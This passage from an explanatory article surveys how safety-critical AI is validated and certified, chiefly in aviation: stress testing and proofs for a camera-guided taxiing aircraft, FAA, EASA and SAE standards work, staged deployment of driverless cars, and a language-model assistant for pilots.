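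The researchers estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, or about one image in 170, by evaluating the stand-in on a fine grid and weighting each predicted failure by its likelihood. The estimate therefore depends on the stand-in being right between the tested points. There is decent evidence that it was, since the same method came within 1% of the true probability on three artificial problems with known answers. But the study varied only two inputs, which are easy to cover, and left weather, time of day, roll angle and other airports to future work.

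They wrote in 2023 that Xwing was using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for its aircraft, alongside the usual DO-178C procedures. They also warned that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed model of normal use. They suggested flying a sample of the safer test points to see whether the real detector gives the same results.

### Covering every kind of failure

The diffusion method of Delecki and colleagues handles many more inputs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of something, such as pictures. The researchers use one to generate sequences of disturbances. They start with ordinary disturbances, measure how close each run comes to failure, and train the model on the disturbances from the closest runs. They then use the model to generate sequences that come even closer, and repeat the process until most of the generated sequences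 cause a failure.

On the lunar lander, with a budget of 100,000 runs, 67% of the diffusion model's sequences caused a failure, compared with 91% for adaptive stress testing. But the failures from stress testing resembled only 3% of those found in the two billion plain runs, while the diffusion model's resembled 88%. On a system that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground, with 1,200 noise values per run, the diffusion model covered 98% of the known failures and stress testing covered 0.2%.

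Stress testing is still useful to an engineer who wants one failure to fix, but missing most of the ways a system can fail is a much bigger problem for a certification argument. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports similar results for cars. In one scenario, an older sampling method produced too few of two common kinds of failure and too many of a rare one, although the diffusion model did not beat it on failure rate.

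Delecki and colleagues could measure coverage only because they had already collected the failures with a method that takes a lot of computation. A developer with a new aircraft would have no such list. In an article on these search methods, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failures. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here because it assumes random runs, and a guided search is not random.

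### One taxiing aircraft, three methods

SISL's work on a camera-guided aircraft shows what proof and simulation can each add. A simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at five meters per second while a camera on its wing takes one picture a second. A small neural network uses the pictures to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into steering.

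*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) began with 400 random simulations in four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 meters from the centerline and never more than about a meter away. Even with no failures in 400 runs, the failure probability could still be as high as roughly 0.75%.

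Next they let a stress tester alter the pictures. Having it choose a new value for every pixel would be impractical, so they used Marabou, the network verifier, for that step. For each picture, Marabou found the small pixel change that would move the steering furthest, and the stress tester chose only the size of the change and which way to push the steering. In a search with two choices per step, the aircraft left the paved surface when each pixel could change by 2.8% of the range from black to white. At 2.7% the search found no failure. The aircraft was easiest to mislead as it crossed the gaps between the centerline's dashes, which gives the designers a specific weakness to fix.

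In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, then attached a second network to the same controller to generate the pictures, as in the taxiing benchmark, and applied reachability analysis to the two networks together. They proved that if the aircraft starts on the runway and points within ten degrees of straight ahead, it settles near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting points near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward.

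One study showed that the aircraft could be steered off the surface, and another proved that it stays on. Both results are correct because they cover different images.

| Method | What it covered | What it assumed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 400 runs, four cloud conditions | The runs represent normal use | Rare failures |
| Stress testing | Sequences of harmful pixel changes | Small changes are likelier than large ones, whatever their pattern | How often such changes occur, and failures the search did not reach |
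| Proof | Every picture the second network can draw | Those pictures include the real views, and simple equations describe the motion | Pixel noise, other weather, other times of day |

The stress test assumes the worst possible pattern for 20 pictures in a row, which a real skid mark is unlikely to match. When the researchers instead tried 5,000 random pixel changes per picture and kept the most harmful, with a limit of 3.5%, the aircraft never strayed more than five meters. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists simplifications that made the proof feasible, including shrinking color pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale ones of 8 by 16.

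This example supports an argument by two of Kochenderfer's colleagues. Corso and Katz (2022) argued that regulation should require a wide variety of methods before certification, in a seminar titled *Verification and Validation of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems* that used the taxiing aircraft as its example. A regulator who had seen only the proof would not know about the gaps between the dashes, and one who had seen only the stress test would not know how well the controller copes with ordinary views.

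The three taxiing tests all used images from X-Plane, so an error in how X-Plane draws runways could make all of them wrong. Their combined results also don't give a single failure probability. Corso told Stanford HAI that algorithms for testing whole systems were "insufficient" on their own for formal approval, and saw more promise in testing components separately and combining what engineers learn about each.

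### When the model of the world is wrong

Rare failures matter most for certification, and their estimated probability is very sensitive to errors in the model. For example, if a system fails when sensor noise exceeds five standard deviations in one direction, and the noise is normally distributed, it fails about three times in ten million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineer assumed, the failure probability is nearly ten times as high. A billion simulation runs using the assumed value would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be too low by that factor.

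People are harder to model than sensor noise. The pedestrians in the crosswalk study kept a steady course on average and did not react to the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians with limited perception and movement that reproduce ten patterns seen in real crossings. Under the same conditions, they had fewer collisions than the default pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A developer could therefore make a car look safer just by choosing different simulated pedestrians.

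Kochenderfer accepts this point, and told Stanford HAI that with simulation "you can only help build a safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He said there is always another simulation to run and no hard guarantee that the model includes everything. An unrealistic model could make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. He proposes using the most realistic model available and correcting it with experience from a limited deployment.

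Researchers at the universities of Florida and Illinois have tried to build this doubt into the guarantee. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first compute a lower bound on the probability that a system is safe in the conditions they modeled. They then collect data where the system will actually operate and calculate the probability that the model still applies. If the new conditions differ from the modeled ones, confidence in the guarantee falls. They have tested the method only on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so it is still far from use on an aircraft. It also requires data from the new environment, and that data may not include the rare conditions that cause failures.

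### Who writes the requirement?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects that requirements for learned behavior are hard to write. This is a problem for both simulation and proof, because both need a definition of failure.

One reply is to write the requirement for the vehicle instead of the network, so that it doesn't refer to pixels or parameters. For example, Corso and colleagues require that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Boeing did something similar for its own taxiing network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives the main requirement as staying within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

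In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss go further and propose a replacement for tracing requirements to code. The developer lists the conditions in which the network will operate and how often each occurs, and a conventional hazard analysis sets the highest acceptable failure probability. In their illustration, a runway detector is allowed to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. The developer must then show that the network meets this figure, while conventionally certified parts of the aircraft limit and monitor its output. The 0.0058 for Xwing's prototype is a rate per image rather than per approach, so it cannot be compared directly with the figure in the illustration. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that Europe's aviation regulator considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

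For cars, the requirement also has to account for who is to blame for a collision. Corso, Du and colleagues tried a set of formal driving rules that define a proper response to danger, and counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken them. But whether a collision counts as a failure then depends on assumed reaction times and braking limits, which someone still has to choose.

These replies work well for landing and taxiing, where a few distances define success. They seem weaker for a car that has to recognize people. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is easy to write, but nobody can specify what every pedestrian looks like to a camera. Simulation partly avoids this problem, because the simulator records where each pedestrian is and can check whether the car hit one. But it can test the requirement only for the pedestrians it can produce, so much of Koopman's objection still applies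 to the simulator's model of the world.

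## What regulators need and how deployment should grow

For aircraft, a regulator decides whether a simulation was realistic enough for its results to count as evidence. Kochenderfer thinks regulators will need help with this. Aerospace America reported that in January 2026 he told a panel at an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics forum that "there are no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence". He was especially worried about larger autonomous aircraft joining ordinary air traffic.

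Kochenderfer had just written a textbook of such methods, but a method becomes established only when developers and regulators agree on when to use it and how much evidence is enough. They have agreed on this for very few learned components.

### Who is qualified to judge

Kochenderfer told the panel that regulators often lack deep technical expertise at first, so they rely on universities and federally funded research centers. He has worked at both, so he was partly describing a role for people like himself, but the FAA's own documents support him. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, the FAA concedes that it "cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience" for AI. By then it had hired a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists who knew the field. The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*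 made NASA the agency's research partner.

Experts are also in short supply. Stanford founded its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019 and took another five or six years to offer a course on validating AI systems. Kochenderfer said most universities have not yet seen the need for one.

Developers know the most about where their systems fail, and Kochenderfer said they are best placed to describe those limits. But he doesn't want the engineers who build a system to be responsible for all of its validation. Independent validation is hard to arrange. The FAA already lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and congressional investigators criticized that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Even the validation of ACAS X was not fully independent, because Lincoln Laboratory designed the logic and also built the encounter model for testing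 it. It helped that the laboratory had no product to sell and that outside experts and standards bodies reviewed its results.

SISL's search methods could ease this problem. An outside tester can run them without seeing the network's parameters or training data, so a company could keep both secret and still let someone else look for failures. The tester would still need a good simulator, and probably some advice from the developer about which sensors tend to fail. The FAA roadmap proposes an industry standard for this kind of black-box validation but gives no date.

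Insurers might also pay for independent estimates. Two of Kochenderfer's co-authors, Moss and Sydney Katz, founded Valgo, a company that estimates insurance losses from simulation. An insurer loses money if the estimate is too low, so it has a reason to want an accurate one. But an insurer can accept any risk it can price, including risks that a regulator should refuse.

In the Intel interview, Kochenderfer advised developers to engage regulators as early as possible, so that regulators develop an intuition for how the team is validating the system. The FAA asks for the same thing. Officials who helped shape a test plan may find it awkward to reject the results. But for a new kind of technology, waiting seems worse, because a regulator who first sees the evidence at the end has little basis for judging it.

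He also told Stanford HAI that companies have their own interest in making systems safe, not merely certifiable, because a major accident can be catastrophic for the company responsible.

### Starting with a cruise altitude

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. When existing rules don't settle how to approve something new, the agency and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

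Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends a cruise altitude to pilots. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the company's submission, which covered the network's design and intended operating conditions, its data collection and training, and the results of tests against its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

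Collins deliberately chose an easy case, since the altitude adviser is only level D. Aviation standards grade each function by the harm its failure could do, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (none). A Collins engineer told a 2025 conference panel that the aim was to test the certification path, and that doing so took over a year of work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

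The network replaced an algorithm that needed more computing power, much as the ACAS Xu networks replaced a table. It shows that the FAA can agree on how to evaluate a learned component, but provides little evidence about networks that process camera images. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy system: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. This is close to the division of labor Kochenderfer prefers, with networks for perception and more readable methods for decisions. The uses companies most want are therefore very different from running a network at cruise altitude.

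The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA links the work to the EU's AI Act, so unlike the FAA, it has a law to implement.

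Both regulators are counting on a joint standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The joint committee formed in 2019 and hasn't finished it. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a new target of December 31.

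| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Networks frozen after training, with low-risk uses first | Detailed rules, and systems that keep learning in service |
| EASA's first proposal | Assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them | Requirements for each area of aviation, and more independent automation |
| SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard | Frozen networks trained on labeled examples, up to level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, human factors and information security |

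A frozen network is a sensible place to start because it gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can test the exact version that will fly. The limit at level C matters more, because it excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, such as landing an airliner without a pilot to take over. In 2024, the FAA thought common methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. About a year later, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported no agreement on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

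A standard that covers only the network also leaves a gap in human factors, because the value of ACAS X depends heavily on how pilots respond to its alerts. EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on human factors and security.

### Should regulators judge the process or the product?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's deeper concern is that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly.

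Tests never cover everything, so regulators also want to know that the developer followed a careful process. DO-178C relies heavily on judging the process, but this works less well for a neural network, because a team can document every training image and still end up with a network that misses some runways. SISL's methods fit the FAA's view better because they test the finished system and don't depend on how it was trained. In practice, regulators will probably want to judge both the process and the finished system, because the quality of a test set depends on the process that produced it.

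The FAA is also studying an alternative called Overarching Properties, in which the developer argues that the stated behavior is what the aircraft needs (intent), that the system does it (correctness), and that nothing else the system does causes unacceptable harm (innocuity). Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at GE Aerospace, adapted it to machine learning in a report for the agency. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It is hard to show for a network because nobody can identify the parameters that produce behavior beyond what was stated.

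Manufacturers want regulators to add as few new requirements as possible. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that a learned system should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This is persuasive as a rule about how often a system may fail, but less so as a rule about how much evidence it needs, because engineers can read conventional code but not a neural network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), by contrast, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That report also shows how slowly evidence arrives, since it came out in June 2026 and covers research that ended in September 2024.

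### Cars get no approval in advance

Under US car rules, by contrast, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Those standards mainly cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, so meeting them is little evidence of how well a computer drives. States can add their own conditions, and California has long required companies to get a permit before they run driverless cars on public roads.

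This lets companies move faster than they could in aviation and learn from real traffic. It also leaves the developer in charge of most of the validation, an arrangement Kochenderfer warned about at the panel. His case for cars therefore depends more on how companies choose to deploy them.

### Growing in steps

Kochenderfer wants developers to design safety-critical systems in simulation as far as possible and then deploy them gradually. He told Intel that a drone delivery company should spend a long time on small tests in less populated areas before it flies over San Francisco or New York. His main example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which he said gathered plenty of driving data in the steadier weather of California and Arizona before taking on snow in Boston.

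Each stage in this scheme also tests the simulator. If the simulator predicts one hard braking event per thousand miles and the cars record five, the engineers learn before they expand that something in their model is wrong. They correct the model, run the simulations again and then move to a slightly harder place.

Limited deployment provides much less evidence about the worst outcomes. Americans die in traffic at a rate of roughly one per 80 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than that. A pilot program in one city can't quickly drive anywhere near that far. Minor crashes are much more common, so developers can measure those early, but they then have to assume that whatever reduces minor crashes also reduces deaths. The comparison also has to account for driving conditions,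 because a national average includes rural highways and icy roads where a taxi service in a warm city never drives.

The main limit on Waymo as a precedent is that its evidence gets weaker as driving conditions change. Millions of safe miles in Phoenix are decent evidence about safety in Phoenix, somewhat weaker evidence about a similar city, and very little evidence about snow, so expansion has to be slow.

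The FAA's version of staged deployment starts with functions that can do little harm, and with experimental aircraft and small drones. Waymo starts in fewer places, which limits how many people face the risk but doesn't reduce the possible harm to each of them. A driverless taxi can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to take part, even on its first day.

Natasha Neogi of NASA suggested to the January panel that this would be easier to justify if developers started where the new technology clearly replaces something more dangerous. Her example was firefighting drones that keep people out of unsafe areas. Such uses let developers gain experience while reducing risk.

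### The trouble with updates

Learning from deployment helps only if the developer can change the system. Kochenderfer told Intel that he wants systems that engineers can adjust, because air traffic and users' expectations will change. But a retrained network needs new evidence, so a car company that updates its software every month may never collect 240 million miles on one version.

The FAA's roadmap allows a company to use data from service to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often companies can update. It leaves systems that keep learning in flight to future research, because nobody could check each version.

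Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the 2025 conference panel that there may be "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", where companies periodically update a trained model without full recertification. The FAA's research plan cites a similar 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration for evaluating changes to learned medical software throughout its life. A workable version for aircraft might specify in advance what the developer may change and which tests the new network must pass. The developer would also need new tests for each update, or it could end up tuning the network to the known ones.

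Slow updates can also be dangerous. If engineers have a fix for a dangerous failure, the flawed version stays in service until the paperwork is done. The delay is easier to defend when the update only adds a feature.

### A language model in the cockpit

Kochenderfer's lab has moved on to a harder problem, an assistant for pilots in emergencies. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, the university's own account, describes an iPad system that searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

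The team tested the assistant in a full-motion simulator, where they could stage failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Then 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to know how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing faults. When the university announced the trial in January 2026, the researchers were still analyzing the results.

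Having pilots fly both with and without the assistant is a good way to measure workload, because it reduces the effect of differences in skill between pilots, but this design can't show that harmful answers are rare. If each pilot made one flight with the assistant and none got a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about 12%.

A language model is harder to certify than ACAS Xu's networks, which take five numbers and choose among five advisories. A pilot can ask the assistant anything and it can answer in any words, so it is very hard to list the conditions of use or define a failure. The software may also find the wrong page, or find the right one and misstate it. Kochenderfer said the team worked extensively to reduce hallucinations, meaning made-up or distorted information, but that work doesn't show a regulator how many remain. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard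 probably wouldn't help, because developers don't train language models only on labeled examples.

The pilot's judgment is also part of the system. A pilot can reject bad advice, but may not check it when a warning light is on and there are only seconds to act. One test pilot on the team said the flights helped him see which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked. A design that only showed the relevant page of the approved manual might be easier to certify, because the model could pick the wrong page but couldn't invent a procedure. The lab's newer version talks to pilots and can process images, which makes it more useful but harder to validate.

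The university calls the assistant a "copilot", a word the FAA roadmap rules out. The agency argues that such language blurs who is responsible, since only people and companies can be accountable for a flight. It also worries that pilots will expect a machine to fail in the ways a person does. Hallucination is a failure they might not expect, because a human colleague who doesn't know a procedure usually sounds unsure.

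### What aviation might teach

In November 2026, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) announced in *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) that Kochenderfer would become its co-director in January. He said in the announcement that AI could now do things he would not have imagined five years earlier, but he worried about "premature reliance on these technologies before they have been adequately validated". He had said much the same to Stanford HAI in 2025, but now he also asked how countries should coordinate when AI causes security incidents.

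He pointed to aviation and nuclear technology, where international cooperation, shared standards and the exchange of safety information have all been important. In aviation, the FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can prepare one body of software evidence for both regulators. The industry also collects data on small problems that could have led to accidents, and the FAA credits this with much of the improvement in safety.

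Kochenderfer said he wants to find out which lessons apply to AI and what has to be done differently. The biggest difference is probably the incentives. An aircraft maker needs foreign regulators to accept its product, so it gains from a common standard even when the standard takes seven years. Most AI developers can release a model in many countries without asking any regulator first, and they have much less to gain from waiting or from telling their competitors what went wrong.
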